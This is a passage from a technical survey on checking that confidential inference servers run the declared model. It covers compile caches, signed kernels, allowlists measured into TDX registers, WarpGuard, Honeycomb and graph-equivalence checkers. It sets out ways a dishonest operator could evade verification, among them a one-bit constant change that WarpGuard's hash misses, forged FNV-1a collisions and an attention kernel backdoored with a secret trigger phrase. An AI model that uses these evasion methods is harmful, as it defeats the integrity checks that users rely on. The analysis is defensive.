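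Without a cache, every server start includes the full compilation time. If compilation takes 15 minutes, restarting 100 servers would use 25 hours of server time. According to PyTorch, building TensorRT engines for large models takes minutes to hours, so few operators would want to do it on every server.

Switching off a cache may not switch off the ones beneath it. PyTorch has a setting that disables all of TorchInductor's caching, and vLLM has one for its own cache. According to security advice in a vLLM pull request, Triton may still keep a cache in the user's home directory when vLLM's is disabled. Starting from a clean disk and blocking access to remote caches is more reliable than relying on every option being set correctly.

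Without a cache, the most likely problem is an unfamiliar kernel hash, because timing noise can change the autotuner's choice on any start. A verifier who checks individual kernels would have to investigate each unfamiliar hash or fix the tuning choices in advance.

### Putting the cache in the measured image

An operator can fill the cache on a build machine, copy it into the container image and make it read-only, so that the image's hash covers every entry. As with saved tuning results, the build has to cover every input shape and use the same GPU model as the servers. JAX can compile programs for a whole cluster on one machine by simulating the other machines, but the build machine also needs the same number of GPUs per process as the servers.

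With this approach, the server should start about as fast as with any full cache, because the cache, at AWS's figure of 15 MB, is tiny compared with the model.

The weakness is that a cache miss lets the GPU run code that was never in the image. When PyTorch 2.6 finds no entry, it compiles the kernel and tries to save it. If the directory is read-only, PyTorch logs a warning and runs the new kernel anyway, and users see only a slow response.

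The operator can catch this before the server takes any traffic. PyTorch counts the hits and misses for compiled graphs, so a start-up script could send one request of each expected shape and exit if there are any misses. The script should also keep checking for misses afterwards, since a prompt of unexpected length could still cause one.

A read-only cache directory may cause problems even on a cache hit, because PyTorch can unpack stored Triton files to disk before using them. The operator could instead copy the cache from the image to an empty in-memory disk at each start, but that copy is writable, so other software in the virtual machine could alter it before PyTorch reads it.

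The image hash identifies the cache but does not show whether anyone tampered with the compilation on the build machine. Rebuilding the cache and comparing the two may not show this either, because no vendor guarantees that a rebuild will produce identical bytes.

### Signing the key and the output together

An operator who wants to update the cache without replacing the image can sign the entries. The closest published system, described in Red Hat's *Skip the jitters* (2026), packages compiled Triton kernels as container images and signs them with Cosign. A server verifies an image's signature, downloads the image and extracts the kernels.

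A signature for a single entry would need to cover two hashes:

```
key:       f4x7...   (hash of the compilation's inputs)
output:    9c1e...   (SHA-256 of the stored bytes)
signature: covers both lines
```

A signature that covers both the cache key and the compiled output lets the server confirm that the signer approved this output for this key. An attacker could replace the output if the signature covered only the key, or store one model's properly signed kernel under another model's key if it covered only the output.

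The program that checks the signature must be part of the measured software, and it must finish before PyTorch, XLA or TensorRT opens the cache entry, because opening it may run code. It should also pass on the bytes it checked, because an attacker could swap the file before a second read.

None of the caches above has a documented option to do this, but an operator could add it. With Mega-Cache, one signature over the whole bundle is enough, because the bundle contains both the keys and the outputs. The local cache must be empty before the bundle is loaded, or older entries could remain in use. Torch-TensorRT lets developers write their own storage code, which could check each engine before returning it.

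Checking a signature takes very little time compared with hashing the stored bytes. At one gigabyte per second, hashing 15 MB takes a fraction of a second, but hashing a 60 GB engine that includes its weights would take a minute, which is another reason to store engines without weights.

The operator has to decide whether the server should treat a failed check as a cache miss or stop. Treating it as a miss keeps the server available, but lets an attacker force it to recompile by damaging the cache. Stopping makes the problem obvious, but lets the same attacker cause an outage. A verifier who approves only listed kernels should probably prefer the outage, because a recompiled kernel may not be on the list.

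A valid signature shows who approved the entry, but to know how it was produced, the verifier needs a signed statement from a measured compiler, which a later section covers. The signature also remains valid after somebody finds a fault in the kernel, so an attacker could restore the old entry if its cache key has not changed. Signed entries therefore need an expiry date, or the server needs a list of revoked entries.

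## Checking kernels against an allowlist as they load

Signed caches and finished packages cover kernels that somebody prepared in advance. A cache miss, or a compiler that runs on the server, can still send the GPU a kernel that nobody has seen. A verifier can catch it if trusted software on the machine checks each kernel on its way to the GPU:

1. The software intercepts the kernel before the GPU runs it.
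2. It hashes the kernel's code.
3. It adds the hash to a register that the CPU protects and writes the same entry to a log.
4. It lets the GPU run the kernel.
5. The verifier later requests a signed report of the register, checks the log against it and looks up each hash in the allowlist.

Recording has to come before launch, because a hostile kernel that ran first might disrupt the software that was about to record it.

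No published system appears to do all of this for kernels from a machine learning compiler, but most of the parts exist. For example, firmware code from Intel (2025) hashes a block of data, adds the result to a register and writes a log entry while a virtual machine boots. Intercepting kernels as they load on a GPU is harder.

### Replaying the log

RTMR[3] is one of four runtime registers that Intel TDX gives each virtual machine. The Linux patch by Xing (2025), in *[PATCH v5 5/5] virt* exposes each register as a file. Reading the file returns the register's SHA-384 hash, and writing to it extends the register. Arm's and RISC-V's designs for confidential machines have similar registers. According to Ortiz (2024), in *[RFC PATCH v2 0/4] tsm*, the host cannot reach these registers, but the signed report includes them.

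When software extends a register with a kernel's hash, the new value is:

```
new = H(old || hash of the kernel)
```

The two bars mean that the values are joined end to end. If a server loads kernel A and then kernel B, the register ends with a different value than if it loads B first:

```
A, then B:   H( H(0 || a) || b )
B, then A:   H( H(0 || b) || a )
```

Five kernels can load in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, each giving a different final register value. If the verifier might ask for the value before all five have loaded, there are 326 possible values. With 200 kernels, there are about 8 × 10³⁷⁴ orders. The order varies in practice because compilers may build kernels in parallel and requests of different lengths arrive in no fixed sequence. A verifier therefore can't keep a list of acceptable register values.

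The verifier starts from the register's initial value, applies each log entry in turn and compares the result with the value in the signed report. If the two match, the log is complete and in the right order, since a different log with the same result would require a SHA-384 collision. The log can therefore pass through untrusted storage. The verifier then looks up five hashes in the allowlist, whatever order the kernels loaded in.

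A log entry can also hold the kernel's name, the GPU number or the place in the program that launched it. Extending the register with a hash of the whole entry lets the verifier detect later edits to those details. If other software uses the same register, perhaps to record the container's hash, the verifier needs that software's entries too. Programs that keep separate logs can start each one with the register's current value so the verifier can put the logs in order.

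A successful replay shows only what software wrote to the register. If an attacker launches an unlisted kernel without recording it, the log still replays successfully. An attacker with permission to extend the register could also add the hash of an approved kernel that never ran.

The report also reflects only the moment it was generated, so a kernel compiled later will not appear until the verifier requests a new report. A client could request one after each batch of work, but it would learn about an unlisted kernel only after the GPU had processed the data.

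An alternative is to block unlisted kernels on the machine itself. The operator would put the allowlist and a small checking program in the virtual machine and record both in the register before any kernel loads. The program would then refuse any kernel not on the list. The register would have one expected value whatever order the kernels loaded in, and the hospital from the earlier example could release its decryption key once. This design is hypothetical, as nobody appears to have built it for NVIDIA GPUs. Its main drawback is that when two kernels are nearly tied in autotuning, the tuner could legitimately pick an unlisted one and stop the server. A verifier who only reads logs can investigate the unfamiliar hash while the server continues to run.

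### Which bytes to hash

The checking software can hash a kernel when the program hands it to NVIDIA's driver or after the driver has placed it in GPU memory.

Hashing at handover is simpler, but if the program hands over PTX or a fatbin file, the hash does not identify the machine code that runs. Shipping only `.cubin` files mostly avoids this.

Hashing a kernel after it loads covers the machine code, but the loaded bytes may no longer match the file because some instructions contain absolute addresses. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of two of NVIDIA's function-call instructions, CAL and JCAL. If the driver places the kernel at another address on the next start, those instructions, and therefore the hash, could change. The checking software would have to blank out the address fields before hashing.

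The allowlist check should intercept kernel loads at the driver's interface, below PyTorch and XLA, because a check in PyTorch's own loading code would miss kernels that cuBLAS loads itself.

This interface is hard to monitor, partly because its most important steps happen inside NVIDIA's proprietary code. Part of NVIDIA's driver is a library that runs inside the application's process. Gu and colleagues found that this library copies kernel code into GPU memory when the program initialises CUDA. It also prepares the launch commands and links them into the queues that the GPU reads. Their account suggests that the operating system may never handle an individual launch, so a check there could miss some kernels.

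### Who takes the measurement

The check is easiest to put inside the program that uses the GPU, in a wrapper around the driver library. This is adequate if the verifier trusts the program and is worried only about a stale cache or an unexpected tuning choice. It is weak against an attacker who controls the process, because the attacker can change the wrapper's code and the hashes it computes in memory, or load a second copy of the driver library without the wrapper.

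Moving the check into the guest operating system protects it from an ordinary application. Galanou and colleagues built such a recorder for AMD machines using eBPF programs, small programs that Linux checks and runs inside the operating system's kernel. Only the recorder can add entries to the log files, which prevents forged entries. The design doesn't need a runtime register. A separate component signs the evidence and places a hash of it in the hardware report, which also contains the public half of the signing key. Producing the signed evidence took about 12 milliseconds, so a verifier could request it often.

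Galanou and colleagues recorded files, container settings and source code, but not GPU kernels. Linux's built-in Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes files as programs open them. It could record a `.cubin` file in a compile cache, but it would miss a kernel that went straight from the compiler's memory to the GPU. Because it records file access across the whole system, it added up to 62% to the build time when 64 software builds ran at once.

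*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design that protects a language model from a cluster administrator who can open a shell inside the confidential virtual machine. A module in the guest operating system hashes the machine learning application and signs the result. A separate service releases the decryption keys only if the hash satisfies the owner's policy. Attesting the CPU and an H200 GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and the application check added about 15 milliseconds, or 1.3%. The test application did nothing except exit, so a real one with large files might take longer to hash.

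EnclaveX hashes only the CPU application. A torch.compile server would pass this check and then compile whatever GPU kernels it needed. The module could still be a useful base for a GPU kernel check, since the verifier already measures it at boot and the application cannot easily modify it.

### Letting the GPU hash its own code

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2022) moves the hash onto the GPU. It was designed for an A100 without hardware attestation, so the verifier must first establish that the hashing code on the GPU is genuine.

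The verifier runs in a protected area of the CPU on the same machine. It sends random challenges to a small program on the GPU, which computes a checksum over its own code while using every processor and register it can. An attacker who altered the program would need extra instructions to fake the checksum, and the verifier would notice the delay. Once the right answer arrives in time, the verifier trusts the program to hash the kernel that the user wants to run:

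```
h = SHA-256(r || code)
```

The verifier chooses a new random value *r* each time, so an attacker can't replay an old answer. To calculate the expected answer for a new *r*, the verifier needs the kernel's code, so an allowlist of 14,400 kernels would have to hold 14,400 binaries, not just their hashes. If the GPU returned SHA-256(*r* || SHA-256(code)) instead, the allowlist would need to store only the hashes.

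SAGE checks the bytes in GPU memory, whichever compiler or cache they came from. But it assumes the verifier knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed, and it requires trust in NVIDIA's driver and the CUDA runtime. Ivanov and colleagues found it very difficult to control the timing precisely without NVIDIA's help, because NVIDIA publishes little about its machine code. On a newer GPU with hardware attestation, NVIDIA's firmware could presumably hash kernels without the timing test, although the GPU's attestation report has no field for the result.

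### WarpGuard: tying each kernel to its launch site

WarpGuard is the closest published system to a launch check on NVIDIA hardware. Before deployment, a trusted machine processes an intact copy of the program and records the hash of every GPU kernel. The operator then has a policy for each place in the CPU program that launches one. With invented values, a policy might be:

```
program:  5d0e...   (hash of the CPU program)
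site:     0x4a10    (position of the launch call)
kernel:   91c0...   (hash of the permitted kernel)
launch:   128 blocks of 256 threads
```

On the device, WarpGuard intercepts each launch with NVBit, a tool for inserting code into GPU binaries. It sends the verifier the kernel's hash, the number of blocks and threads, the launch site and a counter that distinguishes one launch from the next. The verifier can then tell several attacks apart:

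- If the hash is not on any list, somebody has probably altered the kernel.
- If the hash is on the list but belongs to another site, somebody has substituted one approved kernel for another.
- If the hash is right but the blocks or threads differ, somebody has changed the launch settings.

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices, with 8 GB of memory. They ran eight TensorRT models for tasks such as recognising images and estimating a person's pose. Two settings gave very different speeds:

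| What WarpGuard records inside each kernel | Slowdown | Queries per second, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every basic block (a run of instructions with no branches) | 15.5× to 120× | 20.5 |
| Only the start of each function | 1.9× to 6.9× | 82.1 |

These figures are a poor guide to the overhead of checking kernels as they load, because most of the slowdown came from tools that insert tracing code into the CPU program and the GPU kernels, and a load-time check needs no tracing. WarpGuard computes a kernel's hash once and reuses it for later launches. The paper gives no separate figure for the hash and the policy check.

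The prototype also doesn't enforce the policies. Its verifier starts with none filled in, records the launches it observes and prints a summary for a person to inspect. The researchers ran a real attack only to test the tracing. They argue from the design that WarpGuard would detect altered or substituted kernels and changed launch settings, but did not test this.

WarpGuard's threat model treats the operating system, the GPU driver, the CUDA runtime and the component that records launches as trusted. In the prototype, that component runs inside the process it monitors, so an attacker who can write to the process's memory might be able to change the record. The evidence also relies on the operating system, and WarpGuard does not extend a hardware register. A remote verifier who doubts the machine's administrator would need to add that step.

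Launch-site policies may also work less well for frameworks than for handwritten programs. If a framework launches all its kernels from one shared routine, as a compiled model's runtime might, the policy for that site has to allow every kernel in the model and can no longer restrict which kernel runs at which point. The numbers of blocks and threads may also change with the input shape, in which case the policy would need a separate setting for each shape or a formula to calculate them.

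Kernels that PyTorch or TensorFlow compile at run time are outside WarpGuard's scope. Lindenmeier and colleagues explain that such kernels are not in any finished binary, so nobody can map their branches in advance. This is a bigger problem for tracing a kernel's execution than for identifying the kernel, because software can hash a new kernel as easily as an old one. However, its hash will match the allowlist only if the operator has fixed the compiler's choices.

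### Changing a constant without changing the hash

Another problem is that WarpGuard doesn't hash the whole instruction. According to the paper's design and implementation sections, it applies the hash function FNV-1a-64 to each instruction's offset (its position) and opcode (its type, such as a multiplication), but not to its operands (what to multiply, for example).

The example function from the XLA discussion scales a matrix product by 0.125. Suppose the scaling becomes one instruction, at an invented position:

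```
                  offset   opcode   operands
approved kernel   0x40     FMUL     R4, R4, 0.125
altered kernel    0x40     FMUL     R4, R4, 0.25
```

The altered kernel returns numbers twice as large. As a 32-bit value, 0.125 is `3E000000` in hexadecimal and 0.25 is `3E800000`, so the attacker needs to flip only one bit. WarpGuard would compute the same hash in both cases, because it would hash the same pair, (`0x40`, FMUL). An attacker could also replace the constant with zero, which would make the output zero, or change a register so that the kernel read the wrong data.

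The paper's security analysis contradicts this. Lindenmeier and colleagues state there that the hash "covers all instruction bytes, not just branch targets" and would therefore catch an attacker who changed a kernel's code but kept its branches. If the hash did cover every byte, it would detect the new constant. The design and implementation sections both describe the narrower hash, so the prototype probably uses that one. The researchers did not test an altered constant.

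The same weakness could affect non-malicious software. If two models differ only in a constant that the compiler writes into the code, their kernels might have the same opcodes in the same places, and the verifier could not tell them apart.

The researchers may have left out the operands because some contain absolute addresses, but a check that blanked out only those addresses would still catch a changed constant.

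FNV-1a-64 is also unsuitable here. Programmers use it for fast table lookups, where nobody is trying to forge a match. Its output has only 64 bits and each of its steps can be reversed, so an attacker could work forwards from the start of an altered kernel and backwards from an approved hash until the two met. This takes roughly four billion attempts from each end. The attacker could put the bytes being varied in instructions that never execute. SHA-256 prevents this attack, and would add little time because the software hashes each kernel only once.

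### Proving that a kernel is safe

A hash-based check needs to know every acceptable kernel in advance. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, avoided this by analysing each kernel's machine code when it loads and accepting any kernel that they could prove safe. The proof has to establish that:

- the kernel never reads a hardware register before something has written to it;
- every memory access stays within the region where the kernel has permission;
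- execution starts at the proper entry point, and every branch leads to the start of a block of the kernel's own instructions.

One of their examples is a kernel that fills a stretch of memory with a single number. It runs as at most 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes 4 bytes:

```
128 × 256 × 4 = 131,072 bytes
```

The kernel can therefore write at most 131,072 bytes beyond its starting address. Honeycomb can prove the kernel safe if the starting address is far enough from the end of the kernel's private memory. That address isn't known until launch, so Honeycomb records the requirement as a precondition and checks it against the actual arguments at each launch.

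Honeycomb enforces this with a program that runs inside an AMD confidential virtual machine at a higher privilege level than the guest operating system. The program validates each kernel as it loads, and only it can write to the queues that launch kernels. So an application can't bypass the check by sending commands to the GPU itself, as it could with a wrapper inside its own process. Honeycomb also keeps validated code where application kernels can't modify it.

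The proof can also rule out some flaws that a hash check misses, such as the kind of array overflow that Guo and colleagues exploited. Honeycomb should reject a kernel at load if it can't prove that an oversized input stays within bounds.

The slowest kernel took about 30 milliseconds to validate, and the 73 kernels needed to train a small GPT model took 162 milliseconds in total. Validation happens once per load. Each launch took about 8 microseconds longer, which matters mainly for programs that run many very short kernels. The 23 test applications took between 0.89 and 1.27 times as long as on an ordinary AMD system. BERT was 2% slower, and training the GPT model took the same time. Some of these differences came from Honeycomb's replacement driver and from encrypting data transfers, not from the proofs.

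The method suits matrix multiplication because its memory accesses follow a regular pattern. It has difficulty with addresses that depend on data, as in `a[b[i]]`, so the developer has to add a check that runs inside the kernel. ResNet18 and BERT needed no such checks, while the GPT training kernels needed 44, mostly because sorting uses this kind of address. In one scientific program, the added checks increased the running time by 19%, but moving one check out of an inner loop removed the slowdown.

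Developers also had to supply preconditions, about 30 for each matrix multiplication kernel, which Mai and colleagues generated with a script. They found it harder to make PyTorch use the validated kernels and ended up changing the runtime beneath it. A torch.compile server would need a way to supply preconditions automatically for every new kernel.

Honeycomb runs on a single AMD graphics card, the RX 6900 XT, and the prototype did not yet encrypt the memory of the virtual machine that contains the GPU driver. An NVIDIA version would have to decode NVIDIA's machine code, which Ivanov and colleagues had to work out from samples.

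Honeycomb doesn't need an allowlist, which is useful to a verifier when kernel hashes are unstable. If autotuning picks a different tile size after a restart, the new kernel has a new hash but should pass the same proof. A kernel for a prompt of unusual length can also pass, even if it has never been compiled before. A faulty or malicious compiler can't endanger other programs' memory, because Honeycomb analyses the finished binary.

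However, the proof does not identify the model. Changing 0.125 to 0.25 leaves every memory access the same, so the altered kernel passes. A kernel that fills its output with zeros also passes, as does every kernel of a different model, as long as each one stays within its own memory.

A verifier could combine the two methods, accepting listed kernels by hash and validating the rest. An unexpected tuning choice would then no longer stop the server, and the log could mark which kernels had passed only validation. But an operator could run a different model using only unlisted kernels. To prevent this, the verifier would have to restrict which unlisted kernels it accepted, for example by requiring evidence that an approved compiler produced them from the approved graph.

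## Comparing the operator graph with the expected model architecture

A verifier who accepts unlisted kernels because an approved compiler made them from an approved graph needs a way to approve the graph. One approval of the unoptimised graph could then cover every server in a fleet. The check has four steps:

1. Fix a reference graph. The verifier takes an implementation of the declared model that it trusts, such as one the model's developer published, and captures its graph for chosen input shapes and number formats.
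2. Capture the server's graph. Measured software on the server saves the graph when the framework passes it to the compiler.
3. Normalise both graphs, which removes differences in naming and similar details.
4. Compare the results.

Both captures have to treat the weights as inputs, not constants, or the graphs may differ even when the models match.

No published system seems to do all this for a remote verifier. Most of the relevant work comes from researchers who compare graphs to find bugs in machine learning frameworks.

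### Identical graphs

The strictest comparison accepts only graphs that are the same after normalisation. Take the earlier XLA example, which multiplies two matrices, scales the product by 0.125 and flips its sign. Another framework might capture the same function slightly differently:

```
reference                          captured on the server
a_conv = convert(a)                v1 = convert(arg0)
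prod   = dot(a_conv, b)            v2 = dot(v1, arg1)
scaled = multiply(prod, 0.125)     v3 = multiply(0.125, v2)
result = negate(scaled)            v4 = reshape(v3, [1024,2048])
                                   v5 = negate(v4)
```

The server's version uses other names, swaps the two factors in the scaling step and contains a reshape that leaves the shape as it was. A normaliser would number the nodes in a fixed order, sort the operands of operations where order doesn't matter, and delete reshapes that change nothing. Both versions then become:

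```
n1 = convert(in0)
n2 = dot(n1, in1)
n3 = multiply(n2, 0.125)
n4 = negate(n3)
```

The verifier can hash this text and put the hash on its allowlist. The text must keep the shapes, number formats, axes and constants, which the listing above mostly leaves out for brevity. A normaliser that dropped constants would have the same weakness as WarpGuard's kernel hash. The normaliser must also keep the operands of a matrix product in their original order.

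Requiring identical graphs is a fragile test, however. A developer who multiplies by −0.125 in one step instead of several gets the same function but a different hash. The normaliser could be extended to handle this case, but real implementations differ in more awkward ways. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2. Hugging Face's Transformers library computes one of the model's layers with `addmm`, while vLLM uses `linear` for the same layer and stores the weight matrix transposed. The arithmetic is the same, but renaming and sorting cannot make the two graphs identical.

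### Proving two graphs equal by rewriting

A more tolerant comparison accepts any graph that the verifier can prove equivalent to the reference. Equality saturation searches for such a proof using rewrite rules, each pairing two patterns of operations that always give the same result.

An ordinary optimiser replaces one pattern with another, so an early replacement can remove a pattern that a later rule would have matched. Equality saturation keeps both patterns by storing expressions in an e-graph, a structure that groups equal expressions into classes. The search adds expressions and merges classes but never deletes anything, so the order in which it applies the rules matters much less.

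Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, explain the method with a matrix multiplication that several devices share. Here is a version with two devices and small numbers. The reference multiplies these matrices on one device:

```
A = [1 2]     B = [5 6]     A × B = [19 22]
    [3 4]         [7 8]             [43 50]
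```

In the distributed version, device 1 holds the first column of A and the first row of B, and device 2 holds the second column and the second row. Each device multiplies its own pieces. The devices then add their results, in a communication step called an all-reduce:

```
device 1:  [1] × [5 6] = [ 5  6]
           [3]           [15 18]

device 2:  [2] × [7 8] = [14 16]
           [4]           [28 32]

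all-reduce:              [19 22]
                         [43 50]
```

The answers agree for these numbers. The verifier must prove that they agree for all numbers, so the search uses the symbols A1, A2, B1 and B2 for the pieces.

1. The e-graph starts with both graphs in it. `matmul(A, B)` is the reference's output and `add(matmul(A1, B1), matmul(A2, B2))` is the distributed version's output. They are in separate classes.
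2. The verifier records how the inputs relate. A is A1 and A2 side by side, so `columns(A1, A2)` joins the class of A. B is B1 above B2, so `rows(B1, B2)` joins the class of B.
3. The search looks for places where a rule applies. One rule states that `matmul(columns(x1, x2), rows(y1, y2))` equals `add(matmul(x1, y1), matmul(x2, y2))`. The reference's output matches the left side, because the class of A now contains the `columns` form and the class of B contains the `rows` form.
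4. The search adds the right side of the rule, with A1, A2, B1 and B2 filled in, to the class of the reference's output. That expression already exists, as the output of the distributed version, so the two classes merge.
5. The outputs are now in one class, which proves that the graphs are equal.

If both graphs then transposed the result, the two transposes would merge without any further rule, because the same operation on equal inputs gives equal outputs. This is how a proof spreads through a large model. Zhan and colleagues quote the rule in step 3 from Entangle, an earlier checker with handwritten rules.

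### When the search finds no proof

If the search stops with the two outputs in separate classes, the graphs may still be equal, because the list may lack the rule that connects them.

The devices could instead split A by rows. Device 1 would multiply [1 2] by all of B, device 2 would multiply [3 4] by all of B, and the server would stack the two results. This is also correct, but the rule above covers only a split by columns, so a search with no other rule would find nothing to apply.

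Suppose a programmer forgets the all-reduce, so the server returns only device 1's part. The top left entry is then 5 instead of 19. The search again ends with two separate classes, so its result doesn't distinguish a correct split from a serious fault. To show that two graphs differ, someone has to find an input for which their outputs differ, as they do here.

A search can also run out of memory before it finishes. Zulkifli and colleagues' checker, Scalify, could not process Llama 3.1 8B whole on a machine with 16 GB. They solved this by cutting the graph at the boundaries between layers, though this sometimes misses a rewrite that crosses a boundary. They describe Scalify as sound but not complete, meaning that any equality it proves holds if its rules are right, but it can fail to prove that two equal graphs are equal.

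A verifier should therefore treat an unproved graph as unapproved and investigate it with test inputs. If a reviewer concludes that the graph is correct, the verifier can add the missing rule and run the search again.

### Three published checkers

Three recent systems have checked real language models.

Scalify compares a graph for one device with the graph that XLA generates when 32 cores share the work. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's single-device definition with a plan for a complete training step on thousands of GPUs. It translates both graphs into algebra and compares them with Z3, a general-purpose theorem prover, instead of using equality saturation. Emerge, built by Zhan and colleagues, compares the Transformers and vLLM implementations of the same model, both captured with PyTorch's Dynamo.

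| | Scalify | TrainVerify | Emerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model checked | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 671B | Mistral 12B |
| Time for that model | 2 min 37 s | 9.0 hours | 5 min 50 s |
| Checking machine | 6 CPU cores, 16 GB of memory | 32 CPU cores, 1.34 TB | Server with 2 TB and one A800 GPU |
| Known bugs detected | 17 of 19 | 14 of 14 | 10 of 13 |
| New problems found | 5 bugs | 3 classes of faulty plan | 8 issues |
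| What the user must trust | 25 handwritten general rules | Handwritten operator definitions and Z3 | 64 proved rules and 22 that passed tests only |

The times aren't directly comparable, since the three systems check different properties on different machines. Zulkifli and colleagues say that TrainVerify takes days on Llama 3.1 405B, but Lu and colleagues report 8.0 hours for a Llama 3 model of that size spread over 8,192 GPUs. Scalify would probably still be faster, because it treats an array split among many cores as a single object with a record of how it was divided, while TrainVerify analyzes individual elements.

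Both systems avoid checking the full-size computation. Scalify reuses its result when a layer repeats, so its running time grows with the number of layers but hardly with the size of the arrays or the number of cores. TrainVerify shrinks the arrays. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula with different inputs, and Lu and colleagues prove that an equality that holds for suitably small matrices also holds for large ones. The dimension that the two matrices share must be at least two so that there is still an addition to check, which makes the 2 × 2 example above about the smallest possible.

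The bugs show why comparing shapes is too weak. One of the known bugs in Scalify's test set came from Amazon's Transformers NeuronX, where the code reshaped the output of an attention layer when it should have swapped two of its dimensions. A smaller case has the same problem:

```
original      reshaped to 3 × 2     transposed
1 2 3         1 2                   1 4
4 5 6         3 4                   2 5
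              5 6                   3 6
```

Both results have three rows and two columns, but the numbers are in different places. A model with this fault runs without an error message but gives wrong answers.

Emerge is the closest of the three to what a verifier needs, because a verifier would often want to compare a published reference with whatever serving software the operator uses. It also starts without rules. It runs both implementations on the same input and looks for intermediate results that match within a tolerance of 10⁻². For each match it proposes a general rule, such as `linear(a, transpose(c), b)` equals `addmm(b, a, c)`, and tries to prove it with Z3. If an operation is too opaque for a proof, Emerge tests the rule on random inputs instead, which is how it accepted the rule for vLLM's fused attention kernel.

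Across five models, Emerge needed only 54 distinct rules. The rules that appeared in every model dealt with wrappers, number formats and simple algebra, which a good normaliser could probably handle by itself. The differences specific to one model were mostly in attention, embeddings and fused layers.

Rejecting every mismatch is risky because, as Emerge's new findings show, honest operators can fail a comparison with the reference. In some configurations, vLLM ignored a GPT-2 setting that controls how attention weights are scaled. It also lacked a correction that the first Qwen model applies to long inputs. The reference can be wrong too, since Transformers ignored the same GPT-2 setting in one of its attention paths.

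Even a nine-hour proof is practical if the verifier runs it only once per graph. The verifier can prove offline that a new graph is equal to the reference, then add the hash of the normalised graph to its allowlist. When a server later produces the same graph, the verifier needs only the identity check, which takes almost no time. The proof has to run again only when a new version of the framework changes the graph.

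### Comparing numbers on test inputs

The most tolerant method ignores graph structure and checks whether the server's model and a simple reference give similar results on the same inputs. Because this method runs the compiled code on the GPU, it can also expose a compiler fault or an incorrect kernel, which a graph comparison does not cover.

It is hard to decide what counts as a close match. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in a distributed training program that took more than six hours, or 4,000 steps, to change the training loss by 3%, so a developer watching the loss would have missed it for most of that time. TTrace instead compares the arrays passed between parts of the model during a single training step.

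Jiang and colleagues set the limits by measuring how far rounding alone can push the results apart. They run the reference twice, the second time with inputs changed by about the smallest relative amount the number format can represent. The difference between the two runs shows how much the model amplifies rounding errors at each point, and a much larger difference between the reference and the implementation being tested suggests a bug. TTrace can also feed correct inputs into each part separately, so that an early error doesn't make every later part look faulty. It detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for training large models.

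Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, use a similar idea in production at Amazon. One of Plumbline's checks runs a single training step on GPUs and repeats it on a CPU in 32-bit arithmetic, using the model's own published code. For each group of layers it calculates the relative error in the gradients *g*, which are the directions in which training will adjust the weights:

```
s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖
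```

The group fails if *s* is more than four times the larger of two noise levels. One is the difference between two identical GPU runs, and the other is the difference between running the reference in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. If these were 0.2% and 1%, for example, the limit would be 4%.

Running a very large model on a CPU would be slow, so the check uses only the first few layers, enough to include every layer type. On an inference server, a verifier could compare layer outputs instead of gradients, though Plumbline was built for training.

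Across three frameworks and five models, Plumbline found 61 problems, 32 of which caused no visible error. That total covers all of its checks, including those for data and saved files, so the numerical comparison alone found fewer.

Testing is less reliable than proof at finding differences between implementations. Zhan and colleagues ran TTrace on Emerge's 13 known bugs, and it detected 7 while Emerge detected 10, although they developed Emerge themselves. More fundamentally, a test covers only the inputs somebody tried.

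### When the operator supplies the graph

Engineers built all five systems to find mistakes in software they wanted to work, not to resist deliberate deception. An engineer who gives a checker the wrong reference by accident loses some time, but an operator could do so on purpose to pass off one model as another, and could also try to exploit any of the checker's other assumptions. The analysis below is therefore inferred from the systems' designs.

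The operator must not control where the graphs come from. TrainVerify gets both of its graphs from the same training framework, nnScaler, and assumes the single-device graph is correct. An operator who could alter nnScaler could make it produce two matching graphs of the declared model and then run something else. The verifier therefore has to create the reference graph itself, measured software has to capture the other graph, and the compiler has to use that captured copy.

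The verifier also needs to check the relations between the inputs. In the two-device example, step 2 records that A consists of A1 and A2. If the operator declares this but loads different numbers onto device 2, the proof still succeeds because it assumes the declaration is true. Scalify and TrainVerify both obtain these relations from the framework. A verifier could instead split the approved weights itself and compare the hash of each piece with the hash of what the devices loaded.

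Operators shouldn't be able to add rules either. Scalify lets developers write new rules for techniques it doesn't cover. TrainVerify lets them mark a deliberate approximation, then checks the exact version instead. Developers need to mark approximations because DeepSeek-V3 training often restricts which machines can exchange data, so the result differs slightly from the published model. But a dishonest operator could describe almost any change as an approximation.

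Random testing is the easiest part to cheat. An operator could write an attention kernel that works normally unless the input contains a secret phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token phrases, so a verifier who tried a million random ones would have almost no chance of finding the secret one. If the operator built the trigger from ordinary operations in the graph, the search for a proof would fail and expose it, but a trigger inside an opaque kernel could pass all three comparisons.

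Proofs can also miss problems because TrainVerify works with exact real numbers, while computers round. For example, adding 33,554,432 to a value and then subtracting it has no effect in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it turns every value between −1 and 1 into zero, unless the compiler removes both steps. An operator could disable part of a model this way and still have a valid proof. A few ordinary test inputs would reveal the change, so tests are worth running even after a proof succeeds.

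The operator may also recognise the tests. If they all arrive at startup, the server could run them on the expected model and switch to another model afterwards. Tests should look like normal requests and keep arriving at unpredictable times.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) assumes that the person running the model may be dishonest. It audits training runs using quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour and occasional challenges to replay part of the run. Repeating the challenges lowers the chance that a bad run passes. Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It doesn't examine compiled graphs, but a verifier could borrow its surprise checks.

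The operator could do the slow part of a proof, which is searching for the rewrites that connect the two graphs, and send the verifier the resulting list. The verifier would replay the list with its own rules, and a false step would fail immediately. None of the three checkers currently works this way.

### What a matching graph leaves open

Even an honest capture and a correct proof cover only the operations in the graph.

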